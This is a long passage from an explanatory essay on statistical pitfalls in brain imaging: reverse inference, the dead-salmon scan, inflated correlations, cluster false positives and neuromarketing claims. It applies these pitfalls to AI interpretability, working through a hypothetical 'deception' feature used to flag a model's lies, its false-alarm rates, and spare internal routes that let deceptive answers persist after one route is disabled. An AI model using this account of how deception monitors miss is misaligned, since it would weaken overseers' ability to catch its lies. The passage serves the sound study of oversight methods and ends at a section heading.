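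The Neurosynth website showed much higher numbers because Yarkoni and his colleagues had set the prior for every term to 50 percent so that users could compare rare terms with common ones. Lieberman and Eisenberger warned their readers that a displayed probability of 0.82 did not mean an 82 percent chance. Moving from a 50 percent prior to 0.82 implies a Bayes factor of about 4.6, which would raise a prior of 3.5 percent to roughly 14 percent. Lieberman and Eisenberger based their statistical tests on the z-scores, which do not depend on a prior, instead of correcting the probabilities this way.

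In 2016, ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Yarkoni and Poldrack, made this case in *Pain in the ACC?*, a letter to the journal that had printed the original paper. They examined one of the points in the brain that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain. Neurosynth held 647 studies with activity within 8 millimetres of that point. Members of Wager's laboratory sorted the first 240 by hand, using their titles and abstracts. Twelve percent were about pain, and half were about cognition. This check did not depend on which words Neurosynth's software had counted, so it is better evidence than another argument about z-scores would have been.

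Lieberman and Eisenberger made some reasonable points. They showed that many studies had placed the dACC too high, in a neighbouring area involved in movement, which may have made the region seem more active than it is. They also said that by "selective" they had meant only that pain was a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other processes they had compared it with, though few readers would take the word that way in a title.

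The best point Torre, Lieberman and colleagues made in *Reply to Wager et al* (2016), whose title calls for "fair priors", was about the priors. Like Iacoboni's count of amygdala papers, the frequency of pain in a database reflects what researchers choose to study, and pain may well be more common in everyday life than in brain-scan studies. Yarkoni had already conceded that, for all anyone knew, pain could be ten times as common as Neurosynth suggested. Yet a prior of 50 percent isn't obviously fairer, since few people are in pain half the time. Yarkoni concluded that drawing a reverse inference requires choosing a prior, and that in most studies nobody knows the right one.

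Neurosynth was supposed to show how selective a brain region is, and two experienced neuroscientists used it to make one of the strongest claims yet about the dACC, in a paper that passed peer review. The misunderstanding has persisted. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile* (2023), a study of another brain region, used Neurosynth's method with a 50 percent prior and called this "rather conservative", although that prior is far too high for a term that appears in 3 or 4 percent of papers.

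### Weak evidence or a fallacy?

After 2006, some peer reviewers began to reject any reverse inference as a fallacy. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, thought this went too far. He mainly argued that researchers should ask how selective a region is within a particular task, rather than across everything people do in scanners. Suppose volunteers see only snakes and flowers. The amygdala also responds to strong smells and erotic pictures, but neither is present, so its activity is better evidence of fear in this task than it would be in others.

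This is a sound point, and Bayes' rule allows for it, since one can estimate all three inputs for the task at hand. In a blog post on Hutzler's argument, Poldrack (2013) wrote that he had never considered reverse inference wholly fallacious, but he thought Hutzler was using the term much more narrowly than usual. The narrower sense would not have helped the 2007 column much, because a photograph of a politician can set off anxiety, interest, dislike or a memory of last night's debate, and the task did nothing to rule any of these out.

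The philosopher Edouard Machery offered a different defence, also in 2014. He proposed that researchers use brain activity only to compare hypotheses. If the activity is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival, it favours the first, whatever their prior probabilities. In Poldrack's table, activity in Broca's area is 2.3 times as probable when a task involves language as when it doesn't, so it favours the hypothesis that the task involves language, however common language tasks are.

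Machery's proposal avoids the dispute over fair priors, but it shows only which hypothesis the evidence favours. That hypothesis can still be improbable, as when wet pavement slightly favours a burst water main over dry weather. Knowing which theory the evidence favours may be enough for a psychologist comparing two rivals. But a voter who reads that Romney makes people anxious, or a company that wants to know whether its model lied, needs to know how probable the claim is.

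So neither Hutzler nor Machery really disputes Poldrack's arithmetic. Reverse inference is a fallacy when someone presents it as proof. It is often weak evidence, and its strength depends on numbers that few imaging papers report.

### A feature labelled "deception"

The same rule applies to language models. Suppose researchers label a feature "deception" and want to use it to flag deceptive answers. In this invented example, 1 percent of all answers are deceptive, and the feature is active in 80 percent of the deceptive answers and 5 percent of the honest ones.

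If 100 out of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and the feature is active in 80 of them and in 495 of the 9,900 honest answers, then it is active in 575 answers in total. Only 80 of those 575, or about 14 percent, are deceptive.

This feature is far better evidence than Broca's area was, with a Bayes factor of 16, which is strong by the usual convention. But deception is so rare that even a small error rate on honest answers makes most of the alarms false. For half the alarms to be right, the feature could be active in only about 0.8 percent of honest answers.

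Now suppose the researchers test the feature on 500 deceptive and 500 honest answers. It is active in 400 of the deceptive answers and 25 of the honest ones, so 94 percent of its alarms are correct. The feature hasn't changed, but the test set has a prior of 50 percent built into it, as Neurosynth's website did. A paper could report the 94 percent accurately and still badly mislead a customer about how often the alarm would be right in daily use.

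An alarm that is right 14 percent of the time can still be useful. A company that reads the 575 flagged answers will find 80 of the 100 deceptive answers without reading the other 9,425. If it runs a second check with the same error rates on the flagged answers, about 72 percent of those flagged again will be deceptive, provided the two checks' errors are independent. If the checks rely on two features of the same model, their errors may well overlap. A company can reasonably use such an alarm to decide which answers to read, but not to announce that the model has lied.

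All this assumes that somebody has measured the two rates, but the usual way of labelling a feature, by reading texts on which it is active, doesn't provide them. This method is better than a typical imaging study in one respect, because the labeller starts from the activity and works out what was going on. But the labeller usually sees the texts on which the feature is most active. The feature may also be weakly active on thousands of texts that have nothing to do with deception, and an alarm with a low threshold would go off for those too. The feature labelled "God", for example, may respond to anything awe-inspiring.

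Researchers often test a feature's label by giving a second AI model the label and a mixture of texts, then scoring how well it predicts which texts activate the feature. A low score shows that the label is bad, and a high score is reassuring. But the score isn't a false-alarm rate, because the mixture usually contains a much higher proportion of activating texts than ordinary use would. To measure that rate for a deception feature, researchers would have to record when the feature activates across a large sample of ordinary conversations and determine which answers were actually deceptive. Determining this is hard because nobody has a reliable list of a model's lies.

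The label can also be too broad, as "language" was in BrainMap. "Deception" might cover lying to a user, writing dialogue for a con man, leaving out an awkward fact or explaining how phishing works. A feature could be highly selective for one of these and useless for detecting the others. Features can be much narrower than brain regions, which is an advantage because Poldrack's cubes suggest that smaller units are more selective. But researchers who train a second SAE on the same model may not find the same features again, whereas a brain region stays in the same place.

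### Changing a feature and watching the output

Neuroscientists can rarely alter one precise pattern of activity in a healthy person's brain. They can temporarily disrupt a patch of tissue with magnetic pulses, or study patients with brain damage. Researchers who study a language model have much more freedom. They can steer with a feature or remove it, which they call ablation, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged.

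This lets them ask questions that Bayes' rule does not cover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fields and warns that interpretability researchers are repeating some of neuroscience's mistakes. It separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model contains some information, that it uses the information, and that a particular component does a particular job with it.

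A probe can show that a model encodes information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers have found that language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, scientists can read the category of an object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorize it.

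Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a good example of a readable pattern that a model does not depend on. They studied small models that work through a problem in several internal steps, called latent thoughts, without producing text. Other researchers had looked inside one such model, Coconut, while it searched for a route through a network of linked facts. They could identify the candidates it seemed to be evaluating, and these looked like an orderly search that became more accurate with each step.

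Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that had the same training schedule but lacked the loop that was supposed to carry out the search. They then removed Coconut's latent thoughts. Its accuracy on the route problems barely changed, falling from 98.0 to 97.8 percent, so the model did not need the "search" to find its answers. On arithmetic problems, removing the thoughts cut its accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 percent. No one could have told from the readable pattern alone which task depended on the latent thoughts.

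Ablation can miss a component's role, because a model may normally use the component but compensate when it is removed. The team therefore ran another test on the route problems, inserting the latent thoughts from one problem while the model worked on a different one, to see whether it would give the first problem's answer. The inserted thoughts had almost no effect. Together, the two results are fairly strong evidence that the latent thoughts contributed little to the model's answers on this task, at least in models of this size.

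Even when changing a component affects the output, the component's job may remain unclear. Hu and colleagues give the example of the zebra finch, which immediately stops singing properly if scientists suddenly silence a certain region of its brain. But if they destroy the region permanently, the bird's song suffers for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing makes the region look more essential than it is because it disturbs other circuits that normally receive signals from the region. In language models, ablation can make a component look less important than it was. After researchers ablate an attention head, which moves information between words, later parts of the model partly compensate for the loss.

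Suppose that amplifying the "deception" feature makes the model lie more often. The feature might be part of how the model decides to mislead someone. It might instead mark sentences as false, whether in a lie or a fairy tale, or just push the model towards stories about liars. All three would explain the result. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they think a component does and work out what should change, and what should stay the same, if they are right.

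Researchers could ask the model to mislead a user with only true statements. A feature for false sentences should then stay inactive, while a feature for the decision to mislead should be active. They could also ask for a novel with a dishonest narrator, which should activate the false-sentence feature but not the other. These tests are much easier to run than any test a neuroscientist could do on the amygdala, and a researcher who has not run them has little excuse for labeling the feature.

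Steering does not measure false alarms, however. A feature could contribute to every lie a model tells and still be active in 5 percent of its honest answers, perhaps because the model also represents the false answer before giving the true one. The researchers would then be right about what the feature does, but 86 percent of the alarms would still be false.

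## Null tests: a dead salmon and networks with random weights

Reverse inference starts from an active brain region, but sometimes the apparent activity is a statistical accident. A whole-brain scan with 3-millimetre voxels involves roughly 50,000 statistical tests, one per voxel, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. Suppose the task had no effect on the brain, and researchers colour every voxel with a p-value below 0.001. Each voxel still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, so about 50 will be coloured. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so these false positives tend to clump together, which makes them look more like real activity.

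Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive in the whole brain to 5 percent, researchers must test each voxel at a threshold of 0.05 / 50,000, or one in a million. That is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels share noise, and it hides many real effects. Other corrections account for the shared noise, or allow some false positives as long as they average no more than, say, 5 percent of the coloured voxels.

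A null test checks whether an analysis works. Researchers run the whole procedure on something they know lacks what they are looking for, and see whether they find it anyway.

### A salmon looks at photographs

Craig Bennett and his colleagues needed an object to test their scanner settings before a study of human volunteers. Laboratories usually scan a balloon of mineral oil, but Bennett's team wanted something with several kinds of tissue. They tried a pumpkin and a Cornish game hen before Bennett bought a whole Atlantic salmon, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*. They then ran the entire experiment with the fish in the scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They didn't use the data until one of them wanted an example of bad analysis for a seminar.

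The results appeared on a conference poster, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. The team compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They used a threshold of 0.001 and ignored any clump smaller than three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the team applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxel passed, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 percent. (The poster mentions 15 photographs and the later journal article 48, a difference that is unlikely to have mattered to the salmon.)

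At this threshold, 8,064 tests would produce about 8 false positives on average, so 16 is somewhat high. False positives tend to clump together, so their number varies a good deal from scan to scan. The team also did not correct for the similarity between consecutive measurements, which can produce extra false positives.

Statisticians already knew all this, and every major software package included corrections. In a journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues (2010) suggested that researchers skipped them because they did not want to put their results at risk. They also criticized a popular compromise, in which researchers use a fairly strict threshold, ignore very small clumps and make no formal correction. Readers of such a paper cannot tell how many of its findings are likely to be false.

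The salmon scan shows that an uncorrected analysis can find activity in a dead brain, but a single scan can't show how often this happens or how well the corrections work. Bennett claimed little for it. He told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he wanted to encourage the minority of researchers who reported uncorrected statistics to start correcting them. Some bloggers nevertheless said that the fish was still thinking, or that it had a soul.

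### Correlations from hand-picked voxels

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't prevent another error, which Edward Vul and his colleagues publicized in 2009. Vul, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Lehrer in *Voodoo Correlations* that the discovery began a few years earlier, when he and the psychologist Hal Pashler heard a talk that reported a very high correlation between activity in a brain area and how fast people walked out of the room two hours later. They didn't believe the result, but they couldn't say what was wrong with it.

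The problem was that researchers chose voxels for their high correlations and then reported those correlations. In an invented example, 16 volunteers fill in a questionnaire about anxiety, and their brain activity is unrelated to their answers. The researchers look for voxels in which activity rises with anxiety, again at a threshold of 0.001. With 16 people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.71 to pass, and about 50 of the 50,000 voxels will do so by luck. The average correlation in those voxels must therefore be above 0.71. Anxiety then seems to account for half of the differences in brain activity between people, although it accounts for none.

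A stricter threshold would remove most of these voxels, but any that remained would have even higher correlations. This is presumably what Vul meant when he said that researchers' precautions for testing many brain areas worsened the problem he had identified. The usual solution is to choose the voxels with one half of the data and measure the correlation in the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half don't inflate the result.

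Vul's team criticized papers by name, and some of the authors replied. By Vul's account, a few of them first challenged the statistical argument. Others said that the size of a correlation hardly mattered, because they were claiming that a correlation existed in a certain place. This second reply is a fair defence of papers that had corrected properly for multiple comparisons, since their voxels probably did have some real correlation with behaviour. But Vul answered that journals had printed many of these papers because the effects were so large. He said that a brain area that accounts for three quarters of the differences in people's anxiety would be a breakthrough, while one that accounts for 3 percent would be much less impressive.

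Some people also complained about the paper's tone. Vul regretted hurting anyone's feelings, but he thought readers had to know which results they could rely on. By the time the paper came out in a journal, its title had changed from "voodoo" correlations to "puzzlingly high" ones.

### Three million analyses of people at rest

To measure how often an analysis gives false positives, researchers need many scans of people who weren't doing a task. These became available once laboratories started to share their data. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, downloaded scans of 396 healthy people in Beijing and Cambridge who had done no task in the scanner. They pretended that each person had been doing one, for instance for 10 seconds out of every 20. Then they drew random groups of 20 or 40 people and analysed them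 with the three most common software packages, 1,000 times for each combination of settings. If the usual correction worked, about 5 percent of the analyses should have found activity somewhere in the brain.

When they tested each voxel separately, the false-positive rate was 5 percent or lower. But most researchers prefer to test clusters, because this makes weak effects easier to detect. The software keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then checks whether any cluster of these voxels is larger than noise would normally produce. With a threshold of 0.01, up to 60 percent of the analyses found activity that wasn't there. A threshold of 0.001 produced far fewer false positives, though the rate was usually still above 5 percent. The uncorrected compromise that Bennett's team disliked, in this case a threshold of 0.001 and a cluster of about 10 voxels, gave false positives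 in 50 to 90 percent of analyses with four of the five software tools.

The software went wrong because it assumed that the noise in two voxels quickly becomes less similar as the distance between them grows, following a bell-shaped curve. In the real scans the similarity dropped off more slowly, so large clumps of noise were more common than the software allowed for. A permutation test avoids this assumption. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles people between them thousands of times and records the largest clump each time, which shows how large clumps of noise get in these data. The test's false-positive rate was close to 5 percent for comparisons between two groups, although the test sometimes failed when there was only one group.

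The team's published paper, *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016), covered 3 million analyses. In the paper's short statement for general readers, the three overclaimed when they wrote that their results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". Newspapers repeated the number, but it was roughly the total number of papers that mentioned fMRI in the title or abstract.

Thomas Nichols soon regretted this, and worked out a better estimate in a blog post, NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). Of the 40,000 papers, about 80 percent contained original data, and 59 percent of those had corrected for multiple comparisons. Of those, 79 percent had tested clusters, and 24 percent of the papers that tested clusters had used a preliminary threshold of 0.01 or more lenient. That leaves about 3,600 papers, which Nichols rounded to 3,500. He had expected more, but some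 13,000 papers were not counted because they had not corrected at all, and he thought those should be read even more sceptically. In 2018 the team put the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000.

The journal's editors at first refused to print a correction because it concerned interpretation, not fact. That rule is unhelpful for overclaims, since most of them are interpretations. The editors changed their minds within weeks, and *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016) came out in August, less than two months after the paper. The new sentence casts doubt on only "a number of" studies, and its warning is mainly about weakly significant results.

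Many commentators also focused on the paper's highest error rate, 70 percent. Few studies use the settings that produced it, and *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable?*, from BrainFacts, gave 10 to 20 percent as more typical for the common kind of test that looks for activity in one group. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explained that a 70 percent chance of at least one false positive does not mean that 70 percent of findings are false. If 100 studies each find ten real clusters, and 70 of them also find one false cluster, only 70 of the 1,070 clusters, or about 7 percent, are false.

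Flandin and Friston (2017) also objected, in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, that cluster tests fail only with a lenient preliminary threshold, and that this was already well known. Statisticians may have known it, but thousands of papers had used such a threshold. Flandin and Friston also pointed out that the pretended task had the same timing for everyone, so a response that many people shared might look like activity. Other critics doubted that resting people were a proper null, because people lying in a scanner without a task are still thinking about something.

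Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols therefore gave each person a different random timing in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), but the false-positive rates did not fall. They also traced much of the remaining trouble with single groups to signals from bodily processes, including some near a large vein at the top of the head, and solved it by cleaning the data and adjusting the test. A scan of a dead salmon could not have revealed this problem, because the fish has no pulse. The salmon is a safer null than a resting person because it certainly has no thoughts, but its scan contains less of the noise that misleads researchers who study living subjects.

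### Did more researchers correct?

Several surveys have counted how many fMRI papers corrected for multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues examined papers published in five journals in 2008, before the salmon poster, and found that the share that corrected ranged from 60 percent in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* to 75 percent in *Human Brain Mapping*. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) counted papers from 2017 and compared the result with earlier surveys by Carp, by Woo and colleagues, and by Guo, Parlar and colleagues (*The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*, 2014).

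| Survey | Papers from | Number of papers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | 2008 | 490 | 71% |
| Carp | 2007–2012 | 241 | 59% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2010–2011 | 100 | 81% |
| Woo and colleagues | 2010–2011 | 814 | 94% |
| Yeung | 2017 | 388 | 96% |

The steady improvement in the table may partly reflect differences in which papers each survey covered. Carp and Woo covered overlapping years but found correction rates of 59 and 94 percent, probably in part because Woo's team looked only at leading journals. The fairest comparison is between Carp and Yeung, who both searched a general medical database, and there the rate rose from 59 to 96 percent. Even if the surveys exaggerate the change, correction was close to universal by 2017.

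The salmon probably contributed to this, because it was easy to remember and to show to students, but nobody can separate its influence from that of other people pressing for change. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, from 2008, had already called on researchers to account for multiple testing. The salmon team said that the share of uncorrected papers had fallen from between 25 and 40 percent to 10 percent by the time they won an Ig Nobel Prize, a comic award for unusual research, in 2012. Scientific American reported these figures without the data behind the 10 percent.

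Progress was slower on the subtler problem of the preliminary threshold. In Yeung's survey, about 53 percent of the papers that tested clusters used a threshold more lenient than 0.001 or did not report one, compared with about 61 percent in Woo's. Yeung concluded that statistical practice had not really changed since the early 2010s, although the surveyed papers, from the first half of 2017, were rather early to show the effect of *Cluster failure*. The choice of software made a large difference. Among users of SPM, where the default is 0.001, 71 percent used a threshold at least that strict, compared with 23 percent among users of FSL, where the default was 0.01. Many researchers seem to accept the software's default, so a stricter one might have changed more papers than another article about false positives.

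Researchers could also justify a lenient threshold with a citation. In 2009 Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham argued that strict corrections hide too many real effects. (Lieberman later co-wrote the paper that called the cingulate selective for pain.) *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found that 152 of the 225 papers it covered cited the article to justify their threshold. Only 30 of those 152 used the article's default threshold, and none of the 30 matched both the voxel size and the smoothing that the recommendation assumed.

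### Random networks that know a good review

In December 2025, Méloux and colleagues argued in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability needed its own null tests. To demonstrate, they took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and replaced everything it had learned with random numbers. They gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews, recorded its activations, and looked for signs that it could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

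In many layers, the team found some patterns of activation that had a statistically significant correlation with whether a review was positive. Like the salmon's voxels, these correlations came from a large number of uncorrected tests, and the team did not expect them to survive a correction. But a simple probe trained on the activations also did better than chance on sentences it had not seen, and multiple comparisons would not explain that result.

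The probe succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. Suppose the network turns "dull" into [0.4, −1.1, 0.2] and "superb" into [−0.9, 0.3, 0.8]. These numbers are arbitrary, but they stay much the same whenever the words appear, so a probe can learn from labelled examples that one pattern goes with bad reviews and the other with good ones. The comparison with the salmon is imperfect, because the salmon's active voxels were noise and would probably have turned up elsewhere in a second scan, whereas the probe has found real information about the sentences. But the probe's success doesn't show that the *network* had learned to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, since all the learning took place in the probe.

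Méloux and colleagues therefore propose to compare a trained network with random copies of itself instead of with guessing. A researcher trains the same probe on, say, 100 copies with random weights and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of the 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

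They tried this on three kinds of probe. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. BERT may still represent sentiment. The team averaged the activations over each sentence, which may have blurred the signal, and the trained model's lead over the random copies was larger in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

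The third test concerned an earlier finding that a language model's activations contain a rough map of the world. A probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. In Pythia-160m, a small model, much of this information was already in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. A probe on those numbers accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. When the team randomized all the later layers, the figure fell to about 38 percent by the last layer, while in the trained model it rose slightly. So the trained layers add some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

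Interpretability researchers had run such controls before. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output, still looked plausible after they had randomized the network's weights. Others trained probes on random networks at about the same time. More recently, Méloux and colleagues report, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and found features that seemed interpretable. These results weaken the case for treating a sensible label as evidence that a model has learned a concept. A feature in a random network might respond only to one particular word, and a label naming that word would be accurate even though the network had learned nothing.

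A random network is also a weak control, because training changes almost everything about a model, so a trained model can differ from its random copies for reasons unrelated to the researcher's claim. A more demanding control keeps the training and removes only the mechanism in question. Aswal and colleagues used such a control to test Coconut's apparent search, and also to test CODI, another model with latent thoughts, on arithmetic problems. Earlier researchers had translated CODI's thoughts into words and found the intermediate results of the calculation, which they took as a sign that the model was using a scratchpad. Aswal's team found such results even more often in a model without the loop that feeds each thought into the next, but found almost none in ordinary GPT-2, which had no special training. So the method doesn't find intermediate results in every model, but it can't show that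 the loop produces them. This work comes from Grenoble, as does the Dead Salmons paper, so it applies the paper's idea but doesn't test it independently.

These controls take little work. Researchers can randomize a network without retraining it, and they don't need to collect hundreds of brain scans. Méloux and colleagues note that several useful variants, such as scrambling a single part of the network, take no more computation than running the model once.

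### Several explanations that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues consider random networks the easier part of the problem. An explanation can do better on the trained network than on every copy with random weights and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call such an explanation non-identifiable.

They give a small example in which a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals the input. A researcher looking for the circuit that produces the output removes B, sees that the network still works, and concludes that A produces it. A colleague removes A and concludes that B does. Each has run a proper experiment on a trained network and found a circuit that reproduces its behaviour perfectly.

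Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. The researchers need a different experiment. If they set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving only the explanation with both units.

Suppose A and B were two routes by which a model could produce a deceptive answer. A company that found A might disable it and announce that it had removed the deception, while B kept producing the same answers. Large networks often have such spare routes, which is why they can compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

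Méloux and colleagues do not rule out that better methods will eventually find the true mechanism, but they point out that the evidence would still have to single out one mechanism, and current experiments often fail to do so. They recommend that researchers report every explanation that fits, along with their uncertainty, and then look for interventions that would tell the candidates apart. Such interventions were easy to identify in the example, but finding them in a large network, where spare routes may be used only for certain inputs, is an unsolved problem.

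## Neuromarketing: sales claims, critics and industry codes

Neuromarketing companies measure people's brains or bodies while they look at advertisements, packaging or products, and sell clients an interpretation of the results. Eklund's team could test the standard fMRI software because laboratories had shared their scans, but companies that scan shoppers for advertisers seldom share theirs.

The word "neuromarketing" apparently dates from June 2002, when BrightHouse, an Atlanta advertising firm, announced a division that would use fMRI for market research (Fisher, Chin and Klitzman, *Defining Neuromarketing*, 2010). Estimates of the industry's size depend on who counts as a neuromarketer. Kable's lecture slides, *Neuromarketing* (2013), give 5 companies in 2000 and more than 150 in 2010, while Slate (2013) put the number at around 100 that year.

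### What the firms sell

Fisher and his colleagues, who worked in psychiatry at Columbia University, went through the first 1,000 Google results for "neuromarketing" and found 16 companies offering services. Only five offered fMRI, while nine offered electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG locates brain activity poorly, but it is cheap and can follow changes within a fraction of a second, which suits a 30-second commercial. Twelve offered other measurements, such as eye movements, sweating or heartbeat. One used no technology and sold focus groups and other ordinary methods, which it described in the language of neuroscience.

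The team also counted the claims on the 16 websites and the evidence behind them.

| On the website | Companies |
|---|---|
| Promises the "truth" or what customers "really" think | 10 |
| Claims to reveal the unconscious | 10 |
| Links to media coverage | 9 |
| Mentions any limits of the technology | 6 |
| Refers to peer-reviewed publications | 5 |
| Cites evidence for its specific claims | 1 |
| Claims to predict future behaviour | 1 |

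Advertisers mostly want to know what people will buy, but only one company claimed to predict behaviour. The more common claims are much harder to refute than a prediction of behaviour. If a firm reports that shoppers unconsciously dislike a package, and the shoppers say they like it, the firm can reply that the client needed a scan because shoppers can't report unconscious reactions.

Clients usually can't check the measurements either. *Uncovering Emotion* (Stipp and Woodard, 2011), a report for the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an industry body, explains that many vendors use a proprietary formula to combine their signals into a new score. The vendor uses its own judgment to design the formula, relate the score to how people respond to advertising, and turn the result into advice. Suppose a firm gives a shampoo commercial 7.2 for "engagement" and recommends cutting the scene with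 the dog. The client doesn't know how much of the 7.2 came from brain waves and how much from sweat, or whether testing another 20 volunteers would have produced a 5. A journal's reviewers would ask about this, but the firm has no reason to send its report to a journal.

Buyers can't use secrecy to tell good neuromarketing firms from bad ones. In *Do You REALLY Love Your iPhone?*, the industry blog Neuroscience Marketing pointed out that a firm with methods that worked would be crazy to publish them, and that a firm with useless methods could give the same excuse. Ron Wright, who ran the vendor Sands Research, replied under the post that the market would decide, whatever academics thought, and that major brands were repeat customers.

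Repeat business is some evidence that clients are satisfied. But a client that runs only the recommended commercial never learns how well the product would have sold with the rejected one. It could test this by showing each version in different cities and comparing sales. After the 2007 election column, the same blog had asked in *Neuromarketing Shoots Itself in the Foot* for peer-reviewed research of roughly this kind, since marketers already ran such split tests all the time.

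### Emory and "Brain scam?"

The first organized criticism came from people who feared that neuromarketing worked. BrightHouse's scientific director, Clint Kilts, was a psychiatry professor at Emory University and used a university scanner. In December 2003 Gary Ruskin of Commercial Alert, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, wrote to Emory's president to demand an end to the experiments. According to a summary by Rampton, the letter compared the experiments to something from the former Soviet Union.

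Ruskin also argued that the research violated the Belmont Report, the US statement of ethical principles for research on people, because more effective marketing of junk food or political propaganda would do harm. *Neuro-Cola* (2008), a Stanford Law School blog discussion, notes that he warned Emory could lose all its federal research funding. Commercial Alert then asked a federal office and the US Senate to investigate.

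*Hey, What's the Bright Idea?*, an article in Emory University's own magazine, describes a single small study of 13 volunteers, for which BrightHouse paid $4,800. They rated pictures of 100 things, such as cars, dogs and vegetables, from −5 to +5, then looked at the ones they most liked and most disliked while being scanned. The things they liked activated regions associated with reward and part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which other researchers had linked to the sense of self. Kilts concluded that favourite products become part of how people think of themselves, which was itself a reverse inference. He was firm, however, that the brain has no "buy button".

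BrightHouse made a bolder claim on its website. Bleifuss reported in *Neuromarketeers* that the site promised brain patterns "that reveal how a consumer is actually evaluating a product". Commercial Alert more or less accepted this claim. In a letter to Congress, which Kable reproduces, the group asked what would happen if marketers could "literally peer inside our brains" and then trigger the activity that makes people buy.

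The 2004 Nature Neuroscience editorial "Brain scam?" called Commercial Alert's worries premature, because cognitive science was not close to predicting real-world decisions. It described a sceptical view that neuromarketing was little more than a fad that scientists and consultants exploited "to blind corporate clients with science", in which case it was advertisers who needed protection.

BrightHouse's neuromarketing website soon disappeared, and little more was heard of the venture. According to Stanford Law School, the neuroscientist Samuel McClure, known for a study of people drinking Coke and Pepsi in a scanner, believed that Emory had closed it because of threats from consumer groups. Emory's own article says only that Kilts was no longer involved. If McClure was right, Commercial Alert stopped a seller by threatening a university's money, using an argument that exaggerated what the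 seller could do. This tactic could not work against firms without university ties, and the number of those firms kept growing.

### Sixteen people and a ringing iPhone

On 30 September 2011, days before Apple was due to present a new phone, the New York Times published *You Love Your iPhone. Literally* (Lindstrom, 2011), a column by Martin Lindstrom, a branding consultant who had a new book to sell. He described an experiment he had carried out with MindSign Neuromarketing, a firm in San Diego. They scanned eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 while playing them the sound or a video of a ringing iPhone.

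Lindstrom wanted to know whether iPhones were addictive. He reported none of the "classic brain-based signs of addiction". He did report a "flurry of activation" in the insula, which he associated with love and compassion, so he concluded that the 16 volunteers loved their iPhones. The sound had also activated visual areas, and the video auditory ones. Lindstrom called this synesthesia, a condition in which one sense sets off sensations in another, but people who see a phone ring may simply imagine the sound.

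Lindstrom did not describe any comparison with a doorbell or another brand of phone, so readers could not tell whether the iPhone mattered. A ringing phone also usually means that someone is calling, and one commenter on Yarkoni's blog pointed out that even if the scans did show love, it might be love for the caller.

Lindstrom had just as little basis for ruling out addiction, because nobody had an accurate fMRI test for it. Doctors diagnose addiction from behaviour, as Yarkoni noted, so a man who drinks until he loses his job and family is an alcoholic whatever his brain does when he sees a bottle.

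Lindstrom defended himself in the comments on Poldrack's website, writing that MindSign had used "standardized answering methods and completely reproducible results". But as far as Yarkoni could tell, neither Lindstrom nor MindSign had published the study, so nobody else could try to reproduce it. Another commenter, Jared Van Snellenberg, pointed out that pictures of a volunteer's mother and of President Obama both activate a region that responds to faces, so by Lindstrom's logic the volunteer would think Obama was his mother.

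### What the Times printed, and what it left out

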